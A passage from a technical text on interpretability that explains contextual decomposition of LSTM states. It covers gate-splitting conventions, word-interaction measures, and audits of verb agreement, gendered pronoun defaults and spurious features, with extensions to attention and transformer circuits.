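Murdoch and Szlam also tried a cruder version that uses the differences $\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})$ and ignores the later forget gates. It gave many false positives, because a word kept its full score even if the LSTM erased its content soon afterwards.

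To test the scores, they searched for phrases of one to five words that consistently contributed to one class, and ranked them. A simple classifier then found the highest-ranked phrase in each document and returned that phrase's class. On Yelp reviews, which had to be labelled positive or negative, this classifier reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM. Its accuracy was 81.2% with phrases from the cruder version and 65.0% with phrases from gradients. On questions about films, the three classifiers answered 74.3%, 69.4% and 57.4% correctly, and the LSTM 80.1%.

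These results show that cell decomposition finds informative phrases. They are weaker evidence about which phrases the LSTM uses, because Murdoch and Szlam compared the classifiers' outputs with the correct labels rather than the LSTM's predictions. A phrase can predict the label even if the LSTM did not use it. The classifier also failed where the rest of the sentence reversed a phrase's meaning. It treated "gets the job done" as positive in a review that went on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental", while the LSTM correctly labelled the review negative.

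Cell decomposition has two faults that matter for an audit. The first is that a word's score depends on the order of the terms. Suppose the cell has a single entry, to which one word contributes 1 and another contributes 2. If the word that contributes 1 comes first, its score is $\tanh(1) = 0.762$, and the other word's score is $\tanh(3) - \tanh(1) = 0.233$. If the word that contributes 1 comes second, its score is only $\tanh(3) - \tanh(2) = 0.031$. Its score changes by a factor of almost 25, although the final cell is the same in both cases.

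The other fault is that $e_j$ also depends on earlier words, because they affect the gates. In "not good", what the LSTM writes at "good" may reflect "not", yet cell decomposition attributes all of it to "good".

### Averaging over orders

Contextual decomposition looks inside the gates, where reading order is no help at all. A gate adds a term from the current word, terms from the previous state and a bias, all at once. Murdoch and colleagues therefore take every possible order of the terms and average the telescoping differences. For terms $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the share of $y_k$ is

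$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[\tanh\big(S_\pi + y_k\big) - \tanh\big(S_\pi\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders and $S_\pi$ is the sum of the terms that come before $y_k$ in that order. With two terms this is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

For $\tanh(1+2)$, the first term's share is the average of 0.762 and 0.031, which is 0.396. The second term's share is the average of 0.964 and 0.233, which is 0.599. The two shares add up to 0.995, the value of $\tanh(3)$.

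The first term's share depends on the second term. When the first term is fixed at 1, its share is 0.762 if the second term is 0, 0.602 if it is 0.5, 0.396 if it is 2 and 0.381 if it is 5.

Averaging over orders helps when two terms are redundant, a case occlusion handles poorly. If both terms are 5, removing either one barely changes the tanh, so occlusion scores both near zero. Averaging gives each a share of 0.5, because each term comes first in half of the orders and whichever comes first produces nearly all of the output.

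This way of dividing a total is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory. Each player receives the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins the group, over all orders of joining.

Because $\tanh(0) = 0$, the telescoping differences for tanh add up to the full value $\tanh(y_1 + \cdots + y_N)$. For a sigmoid, they add up to $\sigma(y_1 + \cdots + y_N) - 0.5$, because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the remaining 0.5 must also be assigned to a term. The bias is the most natural choice, since the 0.5 doesn't depend on any word.

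Murdoch and colleagues do this implicitly. They report better results when they use only the orders in which the bias comes first, and if the bias $b$ then receives everything present before any word or state enters, its share is $\sigma(b)$, with the constant included. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, write out the phrase's share under this rule. If $\beta$ is the phrase's term and $\gamma$ the term from everything else, the share is

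$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma+b) - \sigma(\gamma+b)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+b) - \sigma(b)\big].$$

If a gate has a bias of 1 and a word adds 2, the gate's value is $\sigma(3) = 0.953$. Putting the bias first gives it 0.731 and the word 0.222. Averaging over both orders and assigning the constant $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to the bias gives the bias 0.651 and the word 0.301. Jumelet and colleagues object to putting the bias first because it gives the bias a larger contribution that doesn't depend on the size of the other terms. After reviewers had read their paper, they discovered this effect and recomputed their results with all orders, which changed the numbers but not the conclusions.

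### From gates to a score

The auditor first chooses a phrase, which may be a single word, and writes every state as a sum of two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t .$$

The β parts hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the γ parts hold everything else, including the effects of interactions between the phrase and other words. In the original method, all four parts start at zero. Jumelet and colleagues instead start from the state their network reaches after a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, and assign that state to γ.

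The next step splits the gates. At a word inside the phrase, the input gate receives four terms, and the averaging rule gives each of them a share:

$$i_t = \underbrace{L_\sigma(W_i x_t) + L_\sigma(V_i \beta_{t-1})}_{i^\beta} + \underbrace{L_\sigma(V_i \gamma_{t-1})}_{i^\gamma} + \underbrace{L_\sigma(b_i)}_{i^b}.$$

For a word outside the phrase, the part of the input gate due to $W_i x_t$ is counted in $i^\gamma$ instead of $i^\beta$. The forget gate splits into $f^\beta$, $f^\gamma$ and $f^b$ in the same way, and the candidate content splits into $g^\beta$, $g^\gamma$ and $g^b$.

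The cell update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ now consists of products of sums, and ordinary multiplication expands them. The first product gives six terms and the second gives nine. Each of the fifteen terms has two factors with known origins, so the auditor can sort the terms by a rule. Murdoch and colleagues give a term to the phrase if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Five terms qualify:

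$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta \odot g^\beta + i^\beta \odot g^b + i^b \odot g^\beta .$$

The other ten make up $\gamma^c_t$. They include every product with a γ factor and the product of the two biases. (Later variants of the method sort some of these terms differently.)

The hidden state follows by splitting the tanh of the cell:

$$h_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t) + o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t) = \beta_t + \gamma_t .$$

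Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate unsplit because splitting it did not improve results in their tests, so words outside the chosen ones can affect $\beta_t$ by opening or closing that gate. Jumelet and colleagues do split the output gate.

After the last word, $W\beta_T$ gives the phrase's contribution to the score of each possible answer, such as "are" or "is". If the LSTM has several layers, the β part of each layer becomes the phrase part of the next layer's input, and the γ part becomes the rest.

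For example, suppose the cell has one entry, which holds 1 after "keys", all of it due to "keys". At "on", the forget gate receives 1 from its bias and 2 from the word, so it keeps 0.953 of the cell. Suppose "on" writes nothing to the cell. If the bias is counted first, 0.731 of the gate's value comes from the bias and 0.222 from "on", so the cell's new value of 0.953 splits into $\beta^c = 0.731$ and $\gamma^c = 0.222$. If the output gate is fully open, the hidden state is $\tanh(0.953) = 0.741$, of which the averaging rule assigns 0.573 to "keys" and 0.168 to the rest.

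Only "keys" has written to this cell, so without its 1 the hidden state would fall from 0.741 to zero. The 0.168 measures an interaction in which "on" helped hold the gate open and "keys" supplied the content that the gate preserved. The original sorting excludes every interaction of this kind from the phrase's part. β for "keys" can therefore be low even when the state depends entirely on "keys".

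Like occlusion, the method needs one forward pass for each word it scores. A single pass can instead split the state among all the words, but the number of orders and subsets to average over grows very quickly with the number of words. According to the documentation of diagnnose, an open-source library that implements both approaches, the simultaneous split becomes infeasible at more than about ten words without approximations. Contextual decomposition avoids this problem because it never splits a gate into more than four terms.

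### Exact sums and conventional shares

Published descriptions differ on whether the method is exact. Murdoch and colleagues call it an exact decomposition, but also describe it as "linearizing" the gates. Arras and colleagues also call it a linearisation, and suspect that it is inaccurate when gates saturate, which would explain why the method failed on a subtraction task. Two 2020 papers, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* and Saphra and Lopez's *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, call it "necessarily approximate".

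The two parts add up exactly to the LSTM's state. In every order, the telescoping differences sum to the full value of the tanh (or of the sigmoid, once its constant is assigned), so their average does too. Expanding the products and sorting the resulting terms into two groups also preserves the total. Saphra and Lopez checked the sum at the network's output scores and found a mean relative error below $10^{-5}$, which is small enough to be rounding error.

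The splitting functions $L$ are also nonlinear. Linearising tanh around zero would replace $\tanh(1+2)$ with $1 + 2 = 3$, about three times the correct value. These functions instead return shares of the correct value, and the shares don't scale with the terms. If we double both terms, the first term's share rises from 0.396 to 0.482, whereas a linear function would double it to 0.793. Jumelet and colleagues avoid the word "linearizing" for this reason.

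How to divide the total remains open. In a footnote, Saphra and Lopez place the important error in how credit is allocated between a phrase and its interactions with other words. Averaging over orders, putting the bias first, and the rule for sorting products are all conventions. Saturation doesn't change the sum, but it makes each term's share depend on the order in which the terms are added. In $\tanh(1+2)$, the term 1 gets 0.762 if it is added first and 0.031 if it is added second, so its average share of 0.396 is not close to either.

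An exact sum is therefore no evidence that a split is right, because an auditor could set β to any vector and define γ as the remainder, and the two would still add up exactly.

Some of the confusion over whether contextual decomposition is exact or approximate comes from its link to Shapley values. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a way to approximate Shapley values in polynomial time. Computing the Shapley value of "keys" for the final answer would require running the LSTM with every subset of the other words present or absent. Contextual decomposition instead applies the Shapley averaging separately inside each activation function, then sorts the products by rule. The resulting parts add up exactly to the LSTM's state, but they only approximate the Shapley values of the whole network.

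Jin and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. Murdoch and colleagues define β as the contribution made "solely" by the phrase, but the formula for the phrase's share contains γ, so the same phrase can receive a different β in a different sentence, just as the share of 1 changed when its partner went from 2 to 5. Jin and colleagues therefore have a language model generate alternative words around the phrase and average the phrase's effect on each activation over these contexts. This scored better than the original method in their evaluations with human judges and automatic measures. But the average describes the phrase's effect across contexts, while an auditor who wants to know why the state after one particular sentence favours "are" needs the contribution of "keys" in that sentence, which should depend on the other words.

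Extending the method to networks with attention requires further conventions, because the softmax that turns attention scores into weights summing to 1 must also be split. Kersten and colleagues set the phrase's part to the softmax of β alone and gave γ the remainder, without any averaging. Like the sigmoid, the softmax gives a nonzero output when its inputs are zero. If β is zero at all $n$ positions, its softmax is still $1/n$ at each, so the phrase receives a share of the attention weights without having contributed to them. Kersten and colleagues' networks with and without attention differed mainly on sentences with plural subjects, where some attributions favoured the wrong verb form.

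The Alan Turing Institute's reference guide entry *Contextual Decomposition* describes the method as unsuitable for transformers, the attention-based networks behind most large language models. The same entry lists *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which adapts the method to transformers and uses it to find the components responsible for a behaviour. On three standard tasks, the paper's rankings of components scored an average of 97% when compared with circuits that researchers had traced by hand, where guessing would score 50%.

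### Word scores on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues tested the original method on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They trained one LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), film reviews in which people labelled every phrase as well as every whole review. This LSTM reached 87.2% accuracy. A second LSTM, trained on Yelp reviews, had an error rate of 4.6%.

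Nobody knows how much each word truly contributes to these networks' answers, so Murdoch and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which give each word a fixed weight and add the weights up, and used those weights as a substitute. On SST, the model reached 83.2% accuracy even though it ignored word order. They then correlated each method's word scores with the weights.

| Method | SST | Yelp |
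|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Contextual decomposition ranked first on SST, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients, and second on Yelp, behind its predecessor. The Yelp comparison covers only reviews of up to 40 words, although the average review has 160. It also leaves out the approximately 6% of the sample for which integrated gradients gave unusable numbers.

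Arras and colleagues call this type of evaluation inadequate. A model that ignores word order gives "good" the same weight in "good film" and "not a good film", while an LSTM can treat the two differently. A method that described the LSTM faithfully would therefore have to depart from these fixed weights, and its results would correlate less with them the more the LSTM used context.

The objection is sound and can be extended. The regression weights describe the training data, not the LSTM. If the LSTM relied on a spurious feature in a way the regression did not, any method that revealed this would score worse, so the standard can mislead an audit. It may also favour contextual decomposition, because a method that removes interactions with other words should come closer to weights that contain no interactions.

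The weights can still serve as a rough check. The two SST models differ by only four percentage points in accuracy, so much of the LSTM's performance could come from the typical sentiment of single words. If a method's scores were unrelated to the weights, that would need explaining. But we can't tell from the difference between 0.758 and 0.724 which of two methods describes the LSTM better.

Arras and colleagues took 1,849 film-review sentences of at least ten words, deleted up to three words from each in order of their scores, and measured how the accuracy of a sentiment LSTM changed. They scaled the results so that deleting random words gives 0 and deleting the words chosen by occlusion (measured in probabilities) gives 100. When they deleted the highest-scoring words from sentences that the LSTM had classified correctly, contextual decomposition reached 92 and gradient times input 66.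 When they deleted the lowest-scoring words from misclassified sentences, to see whether accuracy recovered, the results were 36 and 31. So contextual decomposition was good at finding words that supported the correct answer and much less good at finding words that counted against it. The 92 is more impressive because the scale favours occlusion, which itself measures the effect of removing words.

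### Phrases that disagree with their surroundings

Murdoch and colleagues emphasize phrases more than single words. The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, although "favorite" has a strongly positive weight in the regression, in the 93rd percentile. The other four methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

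They then searched the Yelp reviews for similar cases, in which a strongly positive or negative phrase of up to five words contains a part with the opposite sentiment. Contextual decomposition gave the positive and negative parts clearly separate distributions of scores, while the other methods gave them nearly identical ones.

Murdoch and colleagues repeated the test on longer stretches of text. They looked for SST reviews containing a phrase, between one and two thirds of the review's length, whose label is the opposite of the whole review's. One such review praises an actress and then complains about her choices. They measured how well each method separated positive from negative phrases with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion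 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and cell decomposition were not designed to score phrases, so Murdoch and colleagues added up the scores of single words for these methods.

Arras and colleagues extend their objection to these tests, because a regression weight or a human label for a phrase ignores the rest of the sentence. In this case the methods may be measuring different things. Jin and colleagues give the example of "not interesting". Deleting "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion gives the word a negative score, which accurately reflects the effect of deletion. Contextual decomposition gives the word's contribution apart from its interaction with "not". An auditor who wants to know whether the state would change without "interesting"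 needs the occlusion score. Contextual decomposition is more useful for finding out how the network combined the two words.

### Measuring interactions between words

Because the β of a phrase includes the interactions among its own words, an auditor can isolate those interactions by subtraction:

$$\text{interaction}(A, B) = W\beta^{A \cup B} - W\beta^{A} - W\beta^{B}.$$

Murdoch and colleagues applied this to negation. They searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that start with a negation and continue with something positive or negative, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They calculated each interaction score by subtracting the scores of the negation and the negated part from the score of the whole phrase. The scores for negations that turned a negative phrase positive and for those that did the reverse formed two clearly distinct groups,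 near the opposite ends of the range for all short phrases. When interaction scores were calculated with occlusion, the two groups overlapped around zero.

This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to process negation as a combination of words. A method that gives each word a fixed share of the total can't represent this effect, because it comes from the two words together.

Saphra and Lopez turned the same subtraction into a general measure of how strongly two sets of words depend on each other in a state:

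$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\big\|\beta^{A\cup B} - (\beta^A + \beta^B)\big\|}{\big\|\beta^{A\cup B}\big\|}.$$

The measure is zero if the contributions of $A$ and $B$ simply add. In an LSTM language model trained on English, it was higher for words close together in the sentence's grammatical structure, even among pairs separated by the same number of words.

They also used contextual decomposition on a task where a network can follow an intended rule or rely on a spurious feature. They generated a million random tokens and inserted 1,000 instances of a long-range rule, where an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol some tokens later, much as "either" predicts "or". In one training set, the span between the two symbols was always one of 100 phrases that also appeared often elsewhere in the data. In the other, the spans appeared only between the two symbols.

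LSTMs trained with the familiar phrases never learned to predict the closing symbol after a new random span. Their output alone would suggest that they had memorised the opening symbol together with the phrases. Saphra and Lopez then computed the probability of the closing symbol from the β of the opening symbol alone, on the same new spans. By this measure, the LSTMs trained with familiar phrases learned the rule earlier in training than those trained on unfamiliar spans. They also showed substantially higher measured interdependence between the opening symbol and the span, which grew throughout training.

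Saphra and Lopez conclude that the LSTMs had learned the connection between the two symbols but had built it on top of the familiar phrases. The β of the opening symbol, the intended input, favoured the right answer, but the network still got the answer wrong on new spans because γ, which contains the interactions with the span, outweighed it. An auditor who had looked only at that β would have passed a network that fails when the words between the symbols are new.

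## Deciding which gate interactions belong to the chosen words

In the example of "keys" and "on", the original rule assigns "keys" only 0.731 of the 0.953 left in the cell. It assigns the other 0.222 to γ because "on" helped keep the gate open, although all of the content came from "keys".

These losses compound over a sentence. If five words in a row affect the gate the way "on" does, the cell still holds 0.78, but the part credited to "keys" falls to 0.21.

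The rule can also err in the other direction. Suppose the next word lowers the gate's input by 4 instead of raising it by 2. The gate then keeps only $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$ of the cell. The gate's value splits into 0.731 from the bias and −0.684 from the word. The rule again assigns 0.731 to "keys", about fifteen times what is left in the cell, and puts the −0.684 in γ. An auditor who looked only at β would conclude that the state still records "keys" after the network has erased almost all of it.

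### Content and gate

Each of the fifteen products in the cell update multiplies a share of a gate by a share of the content it gates. Each share comes from the chosen words (β), everything else (γ) or a bias, except that the old cell state has no bias share.

| Gate from | Content from | Products | Original rule | Generalised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | β | 2 | credited | credited |
| bias | β | 2 | credited | credited |
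| β | bias | 1 | credited | credited |
| γ | β | 2 | no | credited |
| β | γ | 2 | no | no |
| γ | γ | 2 | no | no |
| γ | bias | 1 | no | no |
| bias | γ | 2 | no | no |
| bias | bias | 1 | no | only while reading a chosen word |

The last column is the generalised contextual decomposition of Jumelet and colleagues. It credits the chosen words whenever they supply the content, even if other words supply the gate, but not when they only gate other words' content. Jumelet and colleagues justify this with subject-verb agreement. The subject alone determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the network needs that information, so a rule that discards the gating by those words also discards what the subject contributed. They took the distinction from a method that traces credit backwards through an LSTM and passes none of it into the gates.

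In both examples above, the generalised rule credits "keys" with exactly what is left of its content, 0.953 in the first and 0.047 in the second. That makes it the better choice for auditing memory. But neither rule credits the word that closed the gate, so an auditor who wants to find words that erase content has to swap words or measure interactions.

Jin and colleagues use a third rule, which credits a phrase with every product in which it supplies either factor. The word that closed the gate now gets a score, but the credits overlap. With the surrounding words held fixed, "keys" gets 0.953 and "on" gets 0.222, which add up to more than the 0.953 in the cell.

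The product of two biases is harder to justify as a contribution of the chosen words. The network adds this product at every step, regardless of the input, but the generalised rule attributes it to the subject at the step where the subject is the input. If the biases favour singular verbs, some of that preference will appear to come from "key". Jumelet and colleagues therefore also computed versions of the split that isolate the biases or leave them out.

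### The agreement audit

They applied the method to the two-layer LSTM and the test sentences of Lakretz and colleagues, such as "The boys near the car greet". To get each word's relative contribution, they divided its β score for a verb by the verb's full score.

These contributions showed that plural verbs relied on the subject far more than singular verbs did. Singular verbs also got support from words without grammatical number. When the subject was singular and the distractor plural, support for the incorrect plural verb came mainly from the distractor.

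A word's large contribution to "are" doesn't explain why "are" scores higher than "is", because the word may contribute just as much to "is". Jumelet and colleagues therefore also compared the two verb forms using only part of the network's state. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form scored higher.

| Subject, distractor | Whole network | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without bias products |
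|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Plural, none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

When the subject is plural and the distractor is singular, the subject's part alone always favours the plural verb, and the biases' part never does. The network's errors on these sentences must therefore come from the distractor, the biases or the other words. The accuracy gap between the subject's part and the whole network is wider when a name stands between subject and verb, as in "The boys near Pat greet". In such sentences with a plural subject, the whole network favours the correct verb 68.9% of the time, and the subject's part alone does so 98.3% of the time.

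With a singular subject, the biases alone are enough for the network to predict a singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning, meaning that the network predicts the singular unless it finds enough evidence for the plural. This default is in the gate biases. The output biases, constants that the last layer adds to each word's score, are instead higher on average for plural verbs, which are also more frequent in the training text.

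The output biases also lower the figures for singular subjects. If we leave them out of the comparison, the subject's contribution favours the singular verb in 91.3% of the sentences without a distractor, instead of 73.3%, and in over 99% of those with one. A singular subject's contribution therefore usually favours the singular verb, but it is often too weak to outweigh the output biases without the rest of the state.

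The "biases only" column also depends partly on the input. It includes the starting state, and the words still affect the biases' contribution through the gates. In sentences without a distractor, the biases' contribution favours the plural verb in 2.7% of cases when the subject is singular and in 32.7% when it is plural, whereas a fixed default would give the same percentage for both.

### What a default means for dependence

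Despite this result, the swap test shows that the network does not ignore singular subjects. When the distractor is singular, the network scores the singular verb higher in 99.2% of sentences with a singular subject and the plural verb higher in 92.0% of sentences with a plural subject. If the two sets of sentences match one to one, changing the subject's number reverses the preference in at least 91% of pairs. So the network's "is" after "The key on the table" does depend on "key" when the alternative is "keys".

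The word "key" may not affect the prediction of a singular verb when compared with a word that has no number. A network that defaults to the singular predicts a singular verb whenever there is no plural subject, so it would do the same with a blank in place of "key".

The default also limits what accuracy can show. On sentences with a singular subject and a plural distractor, the biases alone are more accurate than the whole network (98.8% versus 87.2%). A network that had learned nothing about subjects could pass a test made up of such sentences, so only sentences with plural subjects can show that this network tracks number.

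### The pronoun audit

Jumelet and colleagues then studied pronouns. "The father likes the woman, because" can correctly continue with either "he" or "she", so accuracy can't show whether a network connects a pronoun to the right person. A decomposition can at least show which noun supports which pronoun.

The dataset has 500 sentences for each combination of a male or female subject with a male or female object. One set uses nouns with a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride", and the other uses job titles that are neutral but stereotyped, such as "doctor" and "nurse". The table shows how often "he" scored higher than "she", with results for the nouns with a definite gender in the middle columns.

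| Subject, object | Whole network | Subject only | Object only | Biases only | Whole network, job titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 100 | 47.2 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 | 100 | 100 | 88.8 |
| Female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 | 88.8 | 100 | 84.6 |

The biases alone favour "he" in every sentence, so "he" after two male nouns is no evidence that the network connected the pronoun to either noun. "She" after two female nouns is better evidence. The network ranks "she" first in nearly 99% of these sentences, although either noun's part alone usually leaves "he" ahead because the output bias is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". Without the output bias, each female noun's part favours "she" in about 99% of these sentences. When the two nouns differ in gender, the network slightly favours the pronoun that matches the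 subject, although the object is closer to the pronoun.

With job titles the asymmetry is much larger. The network predicts "he" in every sentence with two stereotypically male titles (such as "doctor"), but also in 84.6% of sentences with two stereotypically female titles (such as "nurse"). Leaving out the output bias doesn't change this much. In the sentences with two female-stereotyped titles, the part of the prediction due to the subject still favours "he" 75.6% of the time, and the part due to the object 84.0%.

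"He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, so the masculine default matches word frequency. The singular default goes against it, so an auditor can't predict a network's default by counting words. Jumelet and colleagues report similar results for a second language model but say that explaining where defaults come from would require a wider range of models.

### Testing the conventions

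All of these figures average over every order of the terms in a gate. Jumelet and colleagues also published their earlier results, which used Murdoch and colleagues' bias-first ordering, so readers can check their claim that the correction did not change the conclusions.

Some of the numbers changed a great deal. The table compares the two orderings for the subject's part, with and without its bias products.

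| Subject, distractor | Subject only: bias first | Subject only: all orders | No bias products: bias first | No bias products: all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100 | 73.3 | 7.7 | 69.7 |
| Plural, none | 100 | 100 | 65.7 | 100 |
| Singular, plural | 91.7 | 90.3 | 14.3 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 |

The main finding holds under both orderings, since removing the bias products still hurts performance on singular subjects far more than on plural ones. The biases also favour "he" in every sentence of the pronoun test under both orderings.

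Jumelet and colleagues write that without the bias products, the network strongly prefers plural verbs. This was true with the bias first, when a singular subject's part picked the plural verb in more than 85% of sentences, but with all orders it picks the singular verb in 60% to 76% of them.

Both calculations used the same network. Once the bias products are gone, whether a singular subject's content favours the singular or the plural verb depends on a choice that the network's equations don't determine. An audit should therefore repeat its decomposition under each defensible convention: bias first or in every order, original or generalised sorting, output bias included or left out. The verdict can include a conclusion that holds under all of them. If a conclusion changes with the convention, the auditor needs a swap test to decide, because the result of a swap doesn't depend on how anyone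 divides the state.

### How far two spans act together

Instead of assigning interactions to one word or another, an auditor can measure their size with $DI(A,B)$, the interdependence measure of Saphra and Lopez, which divides the interaction between two sets of words by their joint β. The result depends on how interactions are sorted, and Saphra and Lopez use the original sorting. In the single cell from before, with "keys" as $A$ and "on" as $B$, that sorting gives a β of 0.731 for "keys" alone and 0 for "on" alone. The joint β is 0.953, because the gate and the content both belong to the chosen words, so the interdependence is $0.222/0.953 = 0.23$. Under the generalised rule, β for "keys" alone is already 0.953, so the interdependence is zero. The measure also gives one number for the pair, so it doesn't show which word gated the other.

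For English, Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 units on Wikipedia text and measured pairs of words in sentences with known grammatical structure. They defined the syntactic distance between two words as the number of links between them in the sentence's dependency tree, which connects each word to the word it modifies or completes. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

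Interdependence fell with syntactic distance most clearly for words further apart in the sentence. The pattern also held when Saphra and Lopez treated function words such as "the" separately from content words, which they did because function words make their neighbours easier to predict. This is evidence that the LSTM combines words roughly along grammatical lines. It comes from averages over many pairs, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether the network handled a particular sentence correctly.

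Saphra and Lopez examined what the network combines using artificial data in which an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol after a span of random tokens. In the training set with familiar spans, each of the 100 phrases appeared ten times between the two symbols and 1,000 times elsewhere, so the phrase alone was poor evidence that the closing symbol would follow. They added the eight tokens of a span to the chosen words one at a time. In the LSTM trained on unfamiliar spans, the opening symbol alone gave the closing symbol a high probability. In the LSTM trained on familiar phrases, the probability rose substantially with each added token. Since the phrase alone predicts little, the increase must come from its interaction with the opening symbol.

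They needed this evidence because a network could learn the long-range rule faster with familiar phrases without building the rule on them. Familiar phrases produce small prediction errors, which interfere less with learning the rule. In an earlier version of the work, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations*, they computed interdependence from the output scores instead of the hidden state and found the same pattern. But they caution that memorised random phrases may not behave like predictable phrases in real language.

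Not all other methods of measuring interactions reflect what a network has learned. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained models to perfection on artificial grammars and found that some methods recovered the rules, but only in specific configurations.

### Attention in a recurrent network

An attention layer raises the same question, with attention weights in the place of gates. At each position it computes

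$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_1}{\sqrt d},\dots,\frac{q\cdot k_n}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The value $v_i$ is the content from position $i$, and the weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much of it reaches the output. The weight itself depends on the product of a query $q$ from the current position and a key $k_i$ from position $i$, both of length $d$. Content therefore reaches the output only through the joint effect of a query, a key and a value.

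The softmax rule of Kersten and colleagues applies the softmax to β alone, so the chosen words get credit for attention only if they supply both the query and the key. If a network reads "The keys on the table" and "keys" is the chosen word, the first-layer query at "table" contains nothing from "keys", so β is zero at all five positions and its softmax is 0.2 at each. If the real attention weight on "keys" is 0.9, the rule credits "keys" with 0.2 of its value and puts 0.7 in γ. If the real weight is 0.01, the rule still credits 0.2 and puts −0.19 in γ. The original rule makes the same two errors with the forget gate.

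The counterpart of the generalised rule would take the attention weights as given and credit "keys" with 0.9 or 0.01 of its value. Jin and colleagues take this approach in their version for transformers, which avoids splitting the softmax. The drawback is the same as for gates, since a word that only redirects attention gets no credit.

Kersten and colleagues tested a network that combines LSTM layers with one attention head, trained on Wikipedia text in English and Dutch. They counted how often the subject contributed more to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one. For English sentences with a plural subject and a singular distractor, the network ranked the correct verb first in 82.5% of cases, but the subject's contribution favoured it in only 8.8%. For an LSTM without attention, the figures were 93.3% and 54.6%. With singular subjects, the subject's contribution favoured the correct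 verb in over 90% of cases for both networks.

Kersten and colleagues compare this to a singular default but leave the cause open, and their networks do well on both singular and plural subjects. In these sentences, the subject is the only plural word. When the subject is singular instead, the attention network ranks the singular verb first in 86.0% of cases, so it must be using the subject's number to do well on both. The decomposition evidently puts most of that dependence in γ.

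The network's normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size, may add to the problem because Kersten and colleagues apply them to β separately. A β of (0.01, −0.01) then comes out the same as (10, −10), so a word with almost no influence can be given a large contribution. Problems also arise from sources other than attention. Their English LSTM ranked the correct verb first in 96.3% of plural sentences without a distractor, but the subject's contribution favoured that verb in only 35.7%.

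### From words to circuits in transformers

An attention score contains many interactions even before the softmax. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) expands it into products of two features, products of a feature and a bias, and a product of two biases. The same kinds of term appear in an LSTM's input gate and candidate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly splits the score into pairs of learned components, so a researcher can add up selected pairs and see the attention they produce.

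*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the number of feature pairs can grow with the square of the number of features. With 50 active features on each side, there are 2,500 pairs. The paper also notes that the features that determine where a head attends may differ from those that matter for the content it copies. An audit that scores only one of these two sets of features can miss the intended input.

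CD-T, the version of contextual decomposition in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, uses the same strict softmax rule but starts from components of the network instead of words. It looks for a circuit, a small set of attention heads that produces a given behaviour. For each head, β is the difference between the head's output and its average output, and γ is the average. CD-T carries both parts forward to the network's answer and keeps the heads with the largest effect. It then targets these heads, searching earlier layers for heads that contribute to them and ranking each by the size of its β relative to γ.

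Choosing which average to use is like choosing the set of alternatives in a swap test. In one task, the text mentions Mary and John, and the model must then complete a sentence in which John gives an apple to someone. The averages came from the same kinds of sentence with random names, so β captures what is specific to these names and leaves out what all such sentences share.

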